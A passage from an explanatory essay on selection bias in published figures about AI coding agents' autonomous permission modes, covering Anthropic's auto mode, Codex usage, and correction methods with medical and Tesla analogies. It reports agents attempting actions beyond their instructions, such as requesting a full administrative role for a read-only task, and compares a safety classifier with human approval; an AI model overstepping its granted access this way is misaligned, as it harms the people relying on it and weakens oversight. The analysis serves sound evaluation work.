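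Even the better design can't rule out events that affected only the adopters. Murphy-Hill and colleagues give the example of adopters working disproportionately on a product that shipped during the study. This is more of a concern because adoption clustered among colleagues. When more than a quarter of the engineers under the same second-level manager had recently used Copilot CLI, an engineer's odds of trying it were more than three times as high as when none had. A deadline in one part of the company could therefore have raised the output of many adopters at once.

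Comparing the same engineers across weeks doesn't fully solve the problem either. They merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50% more in weeks when they used them on five or more days. The researchers treat this as an association, because the engineers' tasks may have been lighter in the weeks of heavy use.

The Microsoft estimate of 24% provides little support for Anthropic's 25%, although the two are close. Murphy-Hill and colleagues measured the effect of adopting a new agent among engineers who already had AI tools in their editors. Anthropic's figure concerns a permission mode within an agent that people were already using. It would be somewhat surprising if removing permission prompts added as much output as adopting the agent did.

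### Harm in flagged sessions

In Anthropic's study of flagged sessions, a model graded each session for harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged as well as on how many harmful ones there were. Suppose serious harm is equally common in both modes, at 0.1% of sessions, and the pipeline always flags it. The pipeline also flags 1.5% of harmless manual sessions and 4.1% of harmless auto mode sessions. For a million sessions in each mode, the invented numbers would be:

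| Sessions | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless but flagged | 14,985 | 40,959 |
| All flagged | 15,985 | 41,959 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The shares match the published ones exactly, although auto mode prevents no harm in this example. The extra false alarms in auto mode make its flagged sessions look safer.

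The general relationship is simple if harm is expressed as odds, the number of harmful sessions divided by the number of harmless ones:

odds among flagged sessions = odds among all sessions × s / f

Here s is the share of harmful sessions that the pipeline flags, and f is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. In the published figures, the odds are about 2.7 times as high for manual approval as for auto mode. The whole gap could come from f being 2.7 times as high in auto mode, as in the table. It could also come from the pipeline missing harm in auto mode, if it flagged every harmful manual session but only 37% of harmful auto mode sessions.

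Anthropic hasn't published either flagging rate, and the bias could also make auto mode look worse than it is. If the false-alarm rates in the table were swapped, the published shares would imply that serious harm occurred in about 0.27% of manual sessions and 0.04% of auto mode sessions. The true ratio would then be more than seven to one, much better for auto mode than the ratio in Anthropic's figures. Either pattern is plausible, because long autonomous sessions contain more actions that could trigger a flag, while people may use manual approval for sensitive work that looks suspicious even when nothing goes wrong.

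Sensitive work would distort the comparison even if the flagging were perfect. Chad Kunsman, another Gusto engineer in Vorwerck's article, leaves auto mode when a session involves production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Kai Zhou at Nuro does the same when Claude reviews colleagues' pull requests for him. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. If many people follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more opportunities to delete a production database than auto mode sessions, and they could cause more serious harm even if the user's review prevents some of it.

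Differences between users could make either mode look safer than it is. The manual group includes beginners who had never touched the setting, which may raise its rate of harm. But people who choose auto mode may be those who would have checked prompts least carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions more often without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. If those developers had stayed in Manual mode, they might have done worse than the people who chose to stay in it or never left it. The comparison would then understate how much auto mode protects them.

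It is also unclear how much human review the manual sessions received. Anthropic doesn't say whether the manual group includes sessions with the broad allow-rules that nearly half of active terminal users had saved. If it does, some of the harm in that group came from actions that nobody reviewed. Auto mode sets those rules aside, so it could still be an improvement for these users, but the 6.3% wouldn't measure how well people catch mistakes when Claude asks for approval.

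### The paid testers

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoids most of these problems because nobody chose a mode. The testers caught 143 of the planted dangerous commands (13.6%). When Anthropic checked the same commands against the auto mode classifier, the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

Because people and the classifier judged the same commands, differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. It follows that both caught the same 137 commands and missed the same 110. Adding a human check after the classifier would have stopped only six more commands in this experiment, if testers had responded the same way to the commands it allowed.

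A classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so the catch rate has to be weighed against false alarms. In Anthropic's internal test, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, so indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the result. However, that test used employees' actions rather than the testers' sessions.

The artificial setting is a bigger limitation, because the testers had little to lose by approving a bad command. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which might have made them more careful. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that ordinary developers are more attentive. For each of seven types of action, at most 36% of respondents said they often approved it without close review. But people may overestimate how careful they are, and they may not recognise a dangerous command even when they look closely.

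The planted commands were also meant to be obvious. Anthropic describes a subtler case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked it, but many developers could approve such a role without realising how much access it gave. Both people and the classifier might catch fewer of these subtle mistakes. In Anthropic's small sample of real actions that went beyond the agent's instructions, the classifier missed 17%, compared with 11% of the planted commands.

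The experiment also doesn't measure how much harm each mode causes over a whole project, which depends on both how often the agent attempts something dangerous and how often the attempt gets through. People let through 910 of the planted commands, and the classifier let through 116. If those rates held in practice, auto mode sessions would have to contain nearly eight times as many dangerous attempts as manual ones to cause as much harm. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working, so some increase is likely, but an eightfold increase seems implausible.

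In the flagged sessions, serious harm was only 2.6 times as common under manual approval as in auto mode. Real users may be more careful than the testers, auto mode sessions may contain more dangerous attempts, or the flagging may have hidden part of the difference. The experiment is still the best evidence that the classifier catches obvious dangers better than inattentive people do, but it is much weaker evidence about careful developers who keep the prompts on for sensitive work.

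### Tesla's Autopilot figures

Tesla's safety reports show how much the choice of task can matter. Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates the car, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In Tesla's published figures for July 2018 to March 2021, cars with Autopilot engaged had an average of 43% fewer crashes per mile than cars using only safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

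Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, drew on a study of instrumented cars in which 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads he classed as freeways, compared with 30% of miles driven without it. In a large national driving study, drivers crashed about twice as often per mile on other roads as on freeways. If that ratio also applied to Teslas, road type alone would have given Autopilot a 37% lower crash rate, even if it had no effect on safety.

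Goodall recalculated both rates as if 28% of the miles had been on freeways, as in the national study. For the first quarter of 2021, this raised the Autopilot rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles, and the rate without Autopilot from 48.8 to 49.5. Autopilot's average advantage over the eleven quarters shrank from 43% to 10%. In two of those quarters, the adjusted crash rate was higher with Autopilot than without it.

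Goodall also adjusted for the age of Tesla owners, who were more likely than other drivers to be between 50 and 70. This raised the estimated crash rates by about 11%, which matters for a comparison with the general public. The adjustment doesn't explain the gap between the two modes, because he had no separate ages for Autopilot users and applied the same correction to both.

The remaining 10% may not be an effect of Autopilot either. Drivers often switch it off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, when crashes are more likely, and Goodall had no data to adjust for this. His figures for road use came from only 28 cars, mostly around Boston, so the size of the correction is uncertain. But it is probably large, since studies of similar systems in other cars also found that people used them mainly on freeways.

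The choice of comparison group affected the result too. In January 2023, Tesla revised its past figures and merged its two categories of driving without Autopilot, one for cars with active safety features and one for cars without them. Over the same eleven quarters, the average rate without Autopilot became 71.3 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 48.7 in the old category that Goodall had used. Autopilot's unadjusted advantage therefore grew from 43% to about 62%, although its own crash rate had barely changed. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, found the new baseline surprisingly close to the old rate for cars without safety features, given that most drivers leave those features on. The result of a comparison with Anthropic's manual group could similarly depend on whether that group includes sessions with broad allow-rules.

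### Patients who took their placebo

The Coronary Drug Project, a trial that began in the 1960s, shows how much people who choose to follow a treatment can differ from those who don't. Researchers randomly assigned men who had survived a heart attack to one of several drugs or a placebo. Among men assigned to clofibrate, 15.0% of those who took at least 80% of their pills died within five years, compared with 24.6% of those who took fewer. This gap may reflect differences between the two groups of men, even though it looks like strong evidence that clofibrate saved lives.

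But the placebo group showed the same pattern. Of the men who took their placebo faithfully, 15.1% died, compared with 28.2% of the others, according to the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*. The placebo presumably didn't prevent deaths, so men who took their pills must have differed from those who didn't. They may have looked after themselves better, or the sickest men may have stopped taking pills. When the researchers compared everyone assigned to each group, regardless of who took the pills, mortality was 18.2% with clofibrate and 19.4% with placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain.

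The original researchers adjusted the placebo comparison for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, and the gap hardly changed. Similarly, adjusting for job title, country and programming language in agent logs might leave most of the difference between auto mode users and others in place, because the logs don't measure how careful or busy users are.

*Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) also adjusted for what happened to the men during the trial, such as new illnesses and changes in smoking or blood pressure. Murray and Hernán's earlier reanalysis had reduced a gap of 10.9 percentage points to 2.5, with an interval from −2.1 to 7.0. The 2018 version, which used a better method for the timing of deaths, reduced it to about zero. But its interval extended about 12 points in each direction, so on its own it can't exclude a gap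 as large as the original.

Events during a session could affect the choice of permission mode, just as illness affected pill-taking. A developer who sees Claude making mistakes may leave auto mode and start approving actions one by one. Auto mode also returns to manual prompts after repeated blocks. If Anthropic counted such sessions as manually approved, problems that began in auto mode would raise the rate of harm for manual approval. The announcement doesn't explain how the study classified sessions that used both modes. A fair comparison would need a record of what was happening just before each switch.

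## How can the bias be measured or corrected?

In the invented example of experts and non-experts, 79% of logged autonomous sessions succeed, but only 56% would succeed if every session ran in autonomous mode. An analyst with real data would see only the first rate. Several methods can estimate the second, or at least put bounds on it. They differ mainly in the assumptions they require about sessions outside the log. Stronger assumptions make the estimate more precise but also more likely to be wrong.

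### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed the most cautious method, which assumes only that each missing session would have either succeeded or failed. In the example, 18% of sessions opted in and 79% of those succeeded, so the successes in the log make up 14% of all sessions. The overall success rate would be 14% if all the other sessions would have failed in the mode, and 96% if they would all have succeeded. In the earlier notation, the lower limit is E(YS) and the upper limit is E(YS) + P(S = 0).

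The width of this range always equals the share of sessions outside the log, here 82 points, so a larger log with the same opt-in rate does not narrow it. In Anthropic's August count, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass-permissions mode. If only the success rate of those sessions were known, the rate for all sessions could fall anywhere within a 75-point range.

Mild assumptions narrow the range considerably. If the analyst assumes the sessions outside the log would have succeeded no more often than those inside it, the upper limit falls to 79%. If she also assumes they would have succeeded at least half as often, the lower limit rises to 46%. But the developer surveys gave little evidence that people mainly hand over easy work, so even the first assumption could be wrong for some products.

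Bounds are less useful for running times. A run has no maximum length, so a few very long missing runs could raise the average without limit. The median also has no upper limit when more than half of the sessions are missing. The analyst can still bound the share of runs longer than 45 minutes, because a share must lie between 0% and 100%.

Worst-case bounds also can't show whether the mode helps or hurts, because the data don't include how the Manual sessions would have turned out in the mode or how the autonomous sessions would have turned out without it. For a yes-or-no outcome such as success, the range for the average effect is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero.

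### Reweighting the log

An analyst who knows how often each kind of session opts in can make the log resemble the whole population. Let X be the recorded characteristics of a session and e(X) the share of sessions with those characteristics that opted in. Each logged session then counts as 1/e(X) sessions:

E(Y) = E[SY / e(X)]

In the example, the calculation for 10,000 sessions is:

| Sessions | Opt-in rate | Weight | Successes in the log | Estimated successes overall |
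|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, easy tasks | 80% | 1.25 | 760 | 950 |
| Experts, hard tasks | 20% | 5 | 130 | 650 |
| Others, easy tasks | 18% | 5.56 | 504 | 2,800 |
| Others, hard tasks | 2% | 50 | 24 | 1,200 |
| Total | | | 1,418 | 5,600 |

This gives the true rate of 56%, as long as X captures everything that affects both the choice of mode and the outcome. Within each group, S and Y are then unrelated, so the average of SY is e(X) times the group's average outcome, and dividing by e(X) recovers that average. If the analyst knows only the type of user, the weights are 2 for experts and 10 for everyone else, and the estimate is 71%, because those weights don't correct for task selection.

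Weighting also requires every group to opt in at least sometimes. If non-experts never used the mode for hard tasks, no weight could make up for the missing 40% of the work. The analyst could only bound that group's rate, and the overall rate could be anywhere from 44% to 84%. Companies that forbid autonomous modes create the same gap.

Groups that rarely opt in make the corrected estimate noisy. Each of the 80 logged sessions in which a non-expert attempted a hard task represents 50 sessions. The 95% confidence interval is therefore wider for the corrected rate (about 52% to 60%) than for the uncorrected rate (77% to 81%), but only the wider interval contains the true rate.

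Real logs don't label tasks as easy or hard, so an analyst would probably have a language model label them. Even a low error rate would distort the estimate. In the example, weighting by user and task type would give 68% if the labels were right 80% of the time, barely better than ignoring the task, and 62% if they were right 95% of the time. Easy tasks are so much more common in the log that the few mislabelled as hard make up a large share of the tasks labelled hard.

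According to Anthropic, METR's study of Claude Code conversations asked Claude to estimate how long tasks would take without AI, and early results show that the estimates correlated with developers' known completion times from an earlier study. These estimates could be used to measure task difficulty, but many individual tasks may still end up in the wrong difficulty group despite the correlation. Anthropic also warns that its analysis tool is sensitive to how the question is worded, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

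X should also describe the session before the mode influenced it. The number of commands Claude ran would be a poor choice, since removing the prompts may lead to more commands. The expertise ratings in Anthropic's June study have a similar weakness, because they depend partly on how often users correct Claude. A user in an autonomous mode may make fewer corrections simply because she isn't watching each step.

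### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman proposed a way to correct for factors that nobody recorded. His model has one equation for opting in and another for the outcome:

S = 1 if a(Z) + u > 0

Y = b(X) + v

Here Z and X are recorded characteristics, while u and v stand for everything unrecorded. A developer's impatience might be part of u, for example, and the clarity of her instructions part of v. The standard version of the model assumes that u and v follow a joint normal distribution, which suits a continuous outcome such as the logarithm of running time better than a yes-or-no outcome. If u has a standard deviation of 1, v has a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between them is ρ, then the average outcome in the log is

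E(Y | S = 1) = b(X) + ρσ × φ(a(Z)) / Φ(a(Z))

where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. The fraction is the average value of u among those who opted in. In a group where 80% opt in, it is 0.35, because almost anyone would opt in. In a group where only 2% do, it is 2.42, so the few who opt in must have had an unusually strong push. If their outcomes are also unusual, u and v are probably related.

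The analyst estimates the opt-in equation on all sessions, calculates the fraction for each logged session and adds it to the outcome equation as a variable. The fraction's coefficient estimates ρσ, and b(X) then predicts the outcome for everyone.

This is reliable only if Z includes something that affects opting in but has no other connection to the outcome. Otherwise the same characteristics determine both b(X) and the fraction, and the analyst can separate the two only by assuming the shapes of their curves. If an assumed shape is slightly wrong, the correction could be large and spurious.

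According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the offer to switch to auto mode appears on permission prompts for commands in Bash, a widely used command shell, but not on those for PowerShell, a shell most common on Windows. This difference might help measure or correct the bias because it makes opting in slightly easier for Bash users. But Bash users may also work on different kinds of software, in which case the choice of shell would affect the outcome too. Anthropic could avoid this problem by showing the offer to randomly selected users.

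### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

An analyst who can't rule out an unrecorded factor can calculate how strong it would have to be to change her conclusion. Suppose a manager will adopt the mode only if at least half of all sessions would succeed. The reweighted estimate is 56%. If sessions outside the log would succeed d points less often than logged sessions of the same user and task type, the true rate is 0.82 × d points below the estimate. The manager's decision changes once d exceeds about 7.3 points.

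Good automated tests could create a difference of that size. If tests raised the success rate by 25 points and were 30 points more common in the log than among other sessions of the same type, d would be 7.5 and the true rate would be just under 50%. For comparison, task difficulty creates a difference of about 18 points among non-experts in the example, because easy tasks make up 90% of the log and 46% of other sessions, and the agent's success rate is 40 points higher on them. A hidden factor less than half as strong would be enough to reverse the decision.

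Anthropic's comparison of output is fragile for the same reason. Auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans shipped about 25% more pull requests than the comparison group. Suppose some developers ship twice as many as the rest in any mode. If they made up half of auto mode users and a fifth of the comparison group, that imbalance would account for the entire 25%. It seems quite possible, because the logs strongly overrepresent heavy users.

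For a ratio R between two rates, the statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding derived a simple threshold:

g = R + √(R × (R − 1))

A hidden factor can account for the entire ratio between two groups' outcome rates if it is g times as common in one group and makes the outcome g times as likely. If one of these multiples is below g, the other must be above it. In Anthropic's flagged sessions, serious harm was about 2.6 times as common under manual approval, which gives a g of about 4.7. Work on production systems could conceivably be that strong a factor. The threshold applies only to hidden differences between the sessions, and unequal flagging could still explain the gap without any such difference.

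### Assigning the mode at random

Random assignment removes the need to guess at hidden factors. If a company picked 400 sessions at random from all its work and ran each in the autonomous mode, it would know the overall success rate to within about five percentage points. If it also randomly assigned other sessions to Manual mode, it could measure the effect of the mode. It would have to compare sessions by assigned mode, even if some users switched partway through, for the same reason that the Coronary Drug Project compared everyone assigned to each pill.

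People can decline to join a trial, and those who join can choose which tasks to bring to it. METR (2026) ran into both problems when it tried to measure how much AI tools speed up experienced open-source developers. In its first study, from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The second study began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and covered more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on it.

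By then, many developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. METR had cut the pay from $150, which probably also made recruitment harder. In surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

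Tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time among the returning developers and 4% less among the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates a likely lower bound on the true speedup, because the measured speedup can shrink when developers withhold tasks that AI speeds up. In a hypothetical case where AI halved the time needed for a third of tasks and made no difference to the rest, the average saving would be 17% per task. If developers withheld half of the tasks that AI sped up, the average saving on the remaining tasks would be 10%.

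Withholding tasks before the random draw makes the trial less representative, but the comparison is still fair for the tasks submitted. Dropping tasks after the draw is a more serious problem, because the tasks finished with AI may no longer be comparable to those finished without it. Some of METR's participants were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR also found its time records unreliable for people who ran several agents at once, who are presumably some of the most committed users of autonomous modes.

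METR believes that the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, though these may be the most interesting ones. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tested how large the bias might be by adjusting for both tasks and developers, using values chosen to favour high speedups. This gave a speedup of 20%, compared with about 6% for the whole trial. The paper doesn't present 20% as a best guess, but the result shows that plausible selection could hide much of the benefit.

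A trial of permission modes could fail in the same way. Developers who routinely leave an agent running overnight may refuse to join if they might have to approve every command, or they may submit only short tasks. METR's ideas for a new design include shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and a fixed set of tasks for everyone. Fixed tasks would prevent participants from withholding their own, but might not resemble real work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would reduce task selection, but it would make recruitment harder and require more participants for the same precision.

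### Random encouragement

A company can randomly encourage some users to switch the mode on while leaving everyone free to decide. For example, Anthropic could withhold Claude Code's one-time question about switching to auto mode for a few months from a random half of the users who would otherwise see it.

The company would then compare everyone it asked with everyone it didn't, including those who ignored the question, and divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in use of the mode:

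effect = (average outcome if asked − average outcome if not asked) / (share in the mode if asked − share in the mode if not asked)

Suppose the question raises the share of sessions in the mode from 18% to 38%, and the share of all sessions that succeed falls from 60% to 58%. If moving that extra 20% of sessions into the mode caused the two-point drop, the mode lowered their success rate by ten points.

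This works only if the question affects the outcome solely through the mode and doesn't put off people who would otherwise have opted in. The estimate also applies only to sessions where the question led someone to use the mode. It doesn't directly measure the effect for enthusiasts who would have used the mode anyway, or for people who wouldn't use it even when asked. But for a manager considering recommending the mode to staff, people who can be persuaded may be exactly the right group to measure.

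### The August 2026 default switch

Changing a default works like a very strong encouragement, but everyone on the affected plans receives it at the same time. When auto mode became the default for new sessions on 14 August 2026, users sorted themselves into groups that had been hard to tell apart:

| Group | Usual mode before | Usual mode after |
|---|---|---|
| Had already chosen auto mode | Auto | Auto |
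| Had no setting and kept the new default | Manual | Auto |
| Had no setting and went back to prompts | Manual | Manual |
| Had another default and agreed to switch | Their own choice | Auto |
| Had another default and kept it | Their own choice | Their own choice |
| Had a default set by an administrator | The administrator's choice | The administrator's choice |

People who keep the new default haven't necessarily accepted it. Claude Code shows terminal users a notice only once, at the top of the first affected session, and some may have missed it. Refusing auto mode isn't always a sign of caution either, because a user whose default is to bypass permissions ends up with fewer checks by declining it than by accepting.

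The switch could also make task selection easier to see. Users can change from auto mode to Manual mode with one keystroke, so when a developer who normally leaves auto mode on turns it off for certain sessions, she shows which work she doesn't want to hand over.

Data from before and after the switch could show how unusual the earlier volunteers were. In the invented example, 1,800 of 10,000 sessions ran in the mode before the switch. If users afterwards leave it on for everything except 1,200 of the non-experts' hard tasks, the log will contain 8,800 sessions and 5,240 successes, a success rate of 60%. If sessions like the original 1,800 still succeed 79% of the time, the 7,000 sessions that the new default added must have a success rate of 55%. The gap between 79% and 55% measures the selection bias without data on expertise or difficulty. The worst-case bounds also narrow to 52% and 64%,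 because only 12% of sessions remain outside the log.

Estimating how auto mode affects people's work requires a comparison group, since other things also changed in August. Enterprise and API customers are one candidate, because auto mode stayed optional for them until late September. If the success rate across all sessions rose by five points on the plans that switched and by three points on those that didn't, the estimated effect of the new default would be two points. If the new default moved 70% of sessions into auto mode, the estimated effect on the success rate of those sessions would be about three points. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Enterprise administrators could also turn auto mode on for their staff during those weeks, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

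New models are the most obvious complication. Anthropic's *Release notes* list Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. That leaves about three weeks before the switch and two and a half weeks after it without a major model launch, although people were probably still moving to Opus 5 during that time. A longer baseline would include other changes. According to Anthropic's *Week 27 · June 29* (2026), Sonnet 5 became the default model for several plans around the end of June, and subagents, the helpers Claude starts for parts of a task, began running in the background by default.

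Changes to Claude Code itself are harder to avoid, because several came within days of the switch:

- In the week before it, Anthropic (2026) removed a limit of 200 subagents per session and let sessions on the same machine send each other messages. Both changes could make autonomous runs longer.
- In the same week, background sessions began opening draft pull requests only when the task called for one. This could change the number of pull requests even if people finished the same amount of work.
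- In the week of the switch, Anthropic turned on a feature that lets Claude hand a side task to a subagent with a copy of the whole conversation. The desktop app also gained an option to retry an interrupted turn automatically once a usage limit resets.
- Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.230 to v2.1.232 Major Updates* (2026) reports that most agents launched from interactive sessions now run in the background by default.

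A comparison with Enterprise customers would remove the effects of changes that reached both groups equally, but not the effect of a pricing change. From 7 August, Anthropic stopped counting the classifier's work towards usage limits on the plans that were about to switch, so their users could do more in auto mode for the same money. The announcement that day also explained how to adopt the new default early, so an analyst should probably leave out the week between the announcement and the switch.

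Auto mode reached the Pro plan only in the week of 18 May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026), two months after its launch for Team customers. Pro users had about three months to opt in, so some of those who kept the new default might have chosen auto mode themselves given more time. The gap between the volunteers and the rest would then look smaller on the Pro plan than after a longer opt-in period, or larger if the first volunteers were especially keen.

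The extension to all plans on 28 September is a worse natural experiment because Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the same day, six days after Opus 5.5. Organisations with the HIPAA configuration stayed on Manual mode and could serve as a comparison group, but they may do unusually sensitive work. Their terminal sessions also display a reminder of how to switch to auto mode, which encourages them to use it. A longer follow-up would include further changes from November, when Anthropic altered how auto mode handles some actions for users who have telemetry turned off and, three days later, released another model, Fable 5.2.

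Anthropic does not appear to have published any results from the switch, but it has the records for a useful first analysis. The analysis could follow existing accounts from late July to the end of August, grouped by their settings before the announcement. Including accounts that stopped using Claude Code would avoid survivorship bias.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can apply most of these methods only if the company publishes some figures about the sessions outside the mode. At a minimum, a report on an autonomous mode should include:

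- **The opt-in rate.** It should give the shares of users and of sessions in the mode, and how many people could have used it. It should also state who set the default and when it changed.
- **Results by type of user and task.** For each group, readers need the total number of sessions, the number in the mode and the outcome.
- **Exits.** It should state how many users stopped using the product, or turned the mode off, during the period, and how their earlier results compare with everyone else's.
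- **Exclusions.** It should count what the analysts left out at each stage, such as accounts that refused data sharing, scripted runs and sessions that a filter didn't flag.

The definition of an active user affects all of these. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, notes that Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant counts someone as active after a single intentional action in 28 days. Young argues that organisations should instead follow a fixed group of employees, including those who barely use the tool. An employer can do this more easily than a vendor, because it knows who its staff are even if they never open the product. Young acknowledges that his proposed thresholds for sorting groups of employees into stages of adoption are untested, but following a fixed group is useful without them.

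Privacy concerns justify withholding individual records, but not grouped figures. Anthropic released aggregate data from the three outside studies in its pilot after altering or removing less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study. Its June study also reported success by users' level of expertise. A similar breakdown by permission mode could be very short. In the invented example, three numbers for each of the four groups (all sessions, sessions in the mode and successes in the mode) are enough for a reader to adjust the 79% figure to 56%.

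## Do the figures describe typical or future use?

A reader can correct an autonomy figure for selection and still misuse it. The corrected figure covers everyone who uses the product today, but people often quote such figures to show what a normal session looks like or what most users will do in a year or two.

### The median and the extreme

In Anthropic's February data, the 99.9th percentile Claude Code turn rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. By January, about one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than 45 minutes. If those turns were spread evenly across users, a developer who makes 50 requests each working day would have one about every four weeks. Long turns are probably concentrated among fewer people, and many users may never have had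 one.

The median is the better guide to a typical turn, but it doesn't describe a typical piece of work, because a single library upgrade that takes an afternoon could contain dozens of short turns.

After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, and by the time Anthropic published its study the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. Anthropic suspects that two changes contributed, along with causes it hasn't identified: an influx of new users, which doubled the user base by mid-February, and a return from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The influx could lower the percentile even if existing users kept working as before. For example, if established users run a million turns a day, 1 in 1,000 of them longer than 45 minutes, and newcomers add another million, 1 in 2,000 of them that long, then 1 in 1,333 of all turns exceeds 45 minutes and the 99.9th percentile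 falls below 45 minutes.

The return to work after the holidays could explain a peak around the new year, but not most of the rise before it, which began in September. Anthropic could test both ideas by comparing the same accounts in December and February.

### Later figures

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code telemetry up to late April 2026 from clients of Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering work. The median was one minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's figure, although the methods differ.

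Jellyfish measures turns in whole minutes and adds one minute to each, so one minute is the lowest median it could have found. It also counts idle time. One of its long runs lasted more than three hours because the agent was waiting for automated builds and tests, and in another the agent checked a scheduled job every ten minutes. Anthropic presumably counts time spent waiting for slow tests too, so the extra waiting may explain only part of the difference.

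The Jellyfish sample is weak evidence against the hobby-project hypothesis. If company work kept turns short, this sample of company accounts should have a shorter tail than Anthropic's, and it doesn't. But newer models and the different definition could hide such an effect.

Long turns aren't necessarily productive. In the Jellyfish data, the longest 0.1% of turns averaged 0.4 commits (saved sets of code changes), so at least 60% of them contained none. Their average was 20 times that of the shortest 90% of turns, but they lasted at least 94 times as long as the median turn.

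Johnston and colleagues measured how long each person's Codex agents ran in a day, adding together the time of agents that ran simultaneously. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had 2.5 hours of agent running time. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to roughly three agents running around the clock. The totals for outside users were much lower, and the median outside user ran Codex only intermittently. Between April and June, the 99th percentile grew by about 25% for organisational users and 50% for individuals. The heaviest use is therefore also growing in Codex, but it doesn't describe the typical user well, even among OpenAI's staff.

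Published figures on how many people run several agents at once are hard to reconcile. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported that more than 60% of Codex users ran multiple tasks at once at some point in the day. Johnston and colleagues found that about two-thirds of outside users never did so in a whole week, even though a week should offer more opportunities than a day. The daily figure may cover only people who used Codex that day, who would be heavier users than the weekly group. Johnston and colleagues also counted only turns in separate threads that overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

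### Are early volunteers a preview?

Anthropic argues that the longest turns "point to where autonomy is heading". OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) makes a similar claim about the company's own staff, whose use of Codex it considers a likely picture of the future of work. To get from today's volunteers to tomorrow's average user, the argument needs three premises:

1. Later users will come to behave like the early ones.
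2. They will bring similar tasks.
3. The product will stay similar enough for the same behaviour to produce the same figures.

Companies apply the same idea in product design when they study lead users, who have a need before most of the market does. Lead users are informative only if the rest of the market later develops the same need.

OpenAI has some evidence for the first premise. Until August 2025, the average employee produced less than 10% of their tokens with Codex and the rest with ChatGPT. Engineers switched to Codex first, and departments such as legal and recruiting followed more quickly than the engineers had. Johnston and colleagues report that OpenAI's usage in the second half of 2025 looked much like that of outside organisations in June 2026, which would put its staff roughly six to twelve months ahead.

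But outside users may not go on to use agents as OpenAI's staff do. Johnston and colleagues note that if adoption depended only on what the models can do, usage would look similar wherever the same model is available, and it does not. In one week in June, 96.2% of Codex users at OpenAI invoked a skill, a reusable set of instructions for a workflow, compared with 30.4% of organisational users and 25.7% of individuals. They suggest that the differences depend on things like access to files, management expectations and ways of reviewing the agent's work. Some companies may never match OpenAI on these.

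Early use of a new model can also be a poor guide to later use. When Claude Opus 4.7 came out, its 99.9th percentile of turn length in the Jellyfish data rose above 150 minutes, then settled near 90, within the 70 to 100 minutes recorded for Opus 4.6. A forecast based on the peak would have been at least two-thirds too high. Enthusiasts may have tried the model first, or the same people may have tested its limits and then gone back to normal work. Part of the spike could also be chance, because the model had few users at first.

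Employees' use of a product sometimes predicts customers' later use because the company chooses the default settings. In July 2026, staff at Anthropic said that almost everyone there used auto mode, and in August the company made it the default for most customers. This brought customers' settings closer to those of Anthropic's employees, but didn't necessarily change customers' tasks.

The second premise is weaker, because later adopters are already bringing different work. According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), knowledge workers made up about 20% of Codex users in June and were growing in number more than three times as fast as developers. If the number of developers grew by 10% a month and the number of knowledge workers by 30%, knowledge workers would become the majority in a little over eight months. Such growth rates rarely last, but the mix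 could change a lot within a typical forecast period.

The work itself has changed, as well as users' job titles. Johnston and colleagues classified people by what they most often asked Codex to do, so a lawyer who mainly writes scripts counts as a developer. By that measure, between August 2025 and early June 2026 the number of non-developers grew 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold in organisations outside OpenAI, though both groups started small. Among OpenAI's business staff, however, more than a quarter of the work done with Codex was still engineering or coding, so some newcomers do use it for the same kind of task as early users did.

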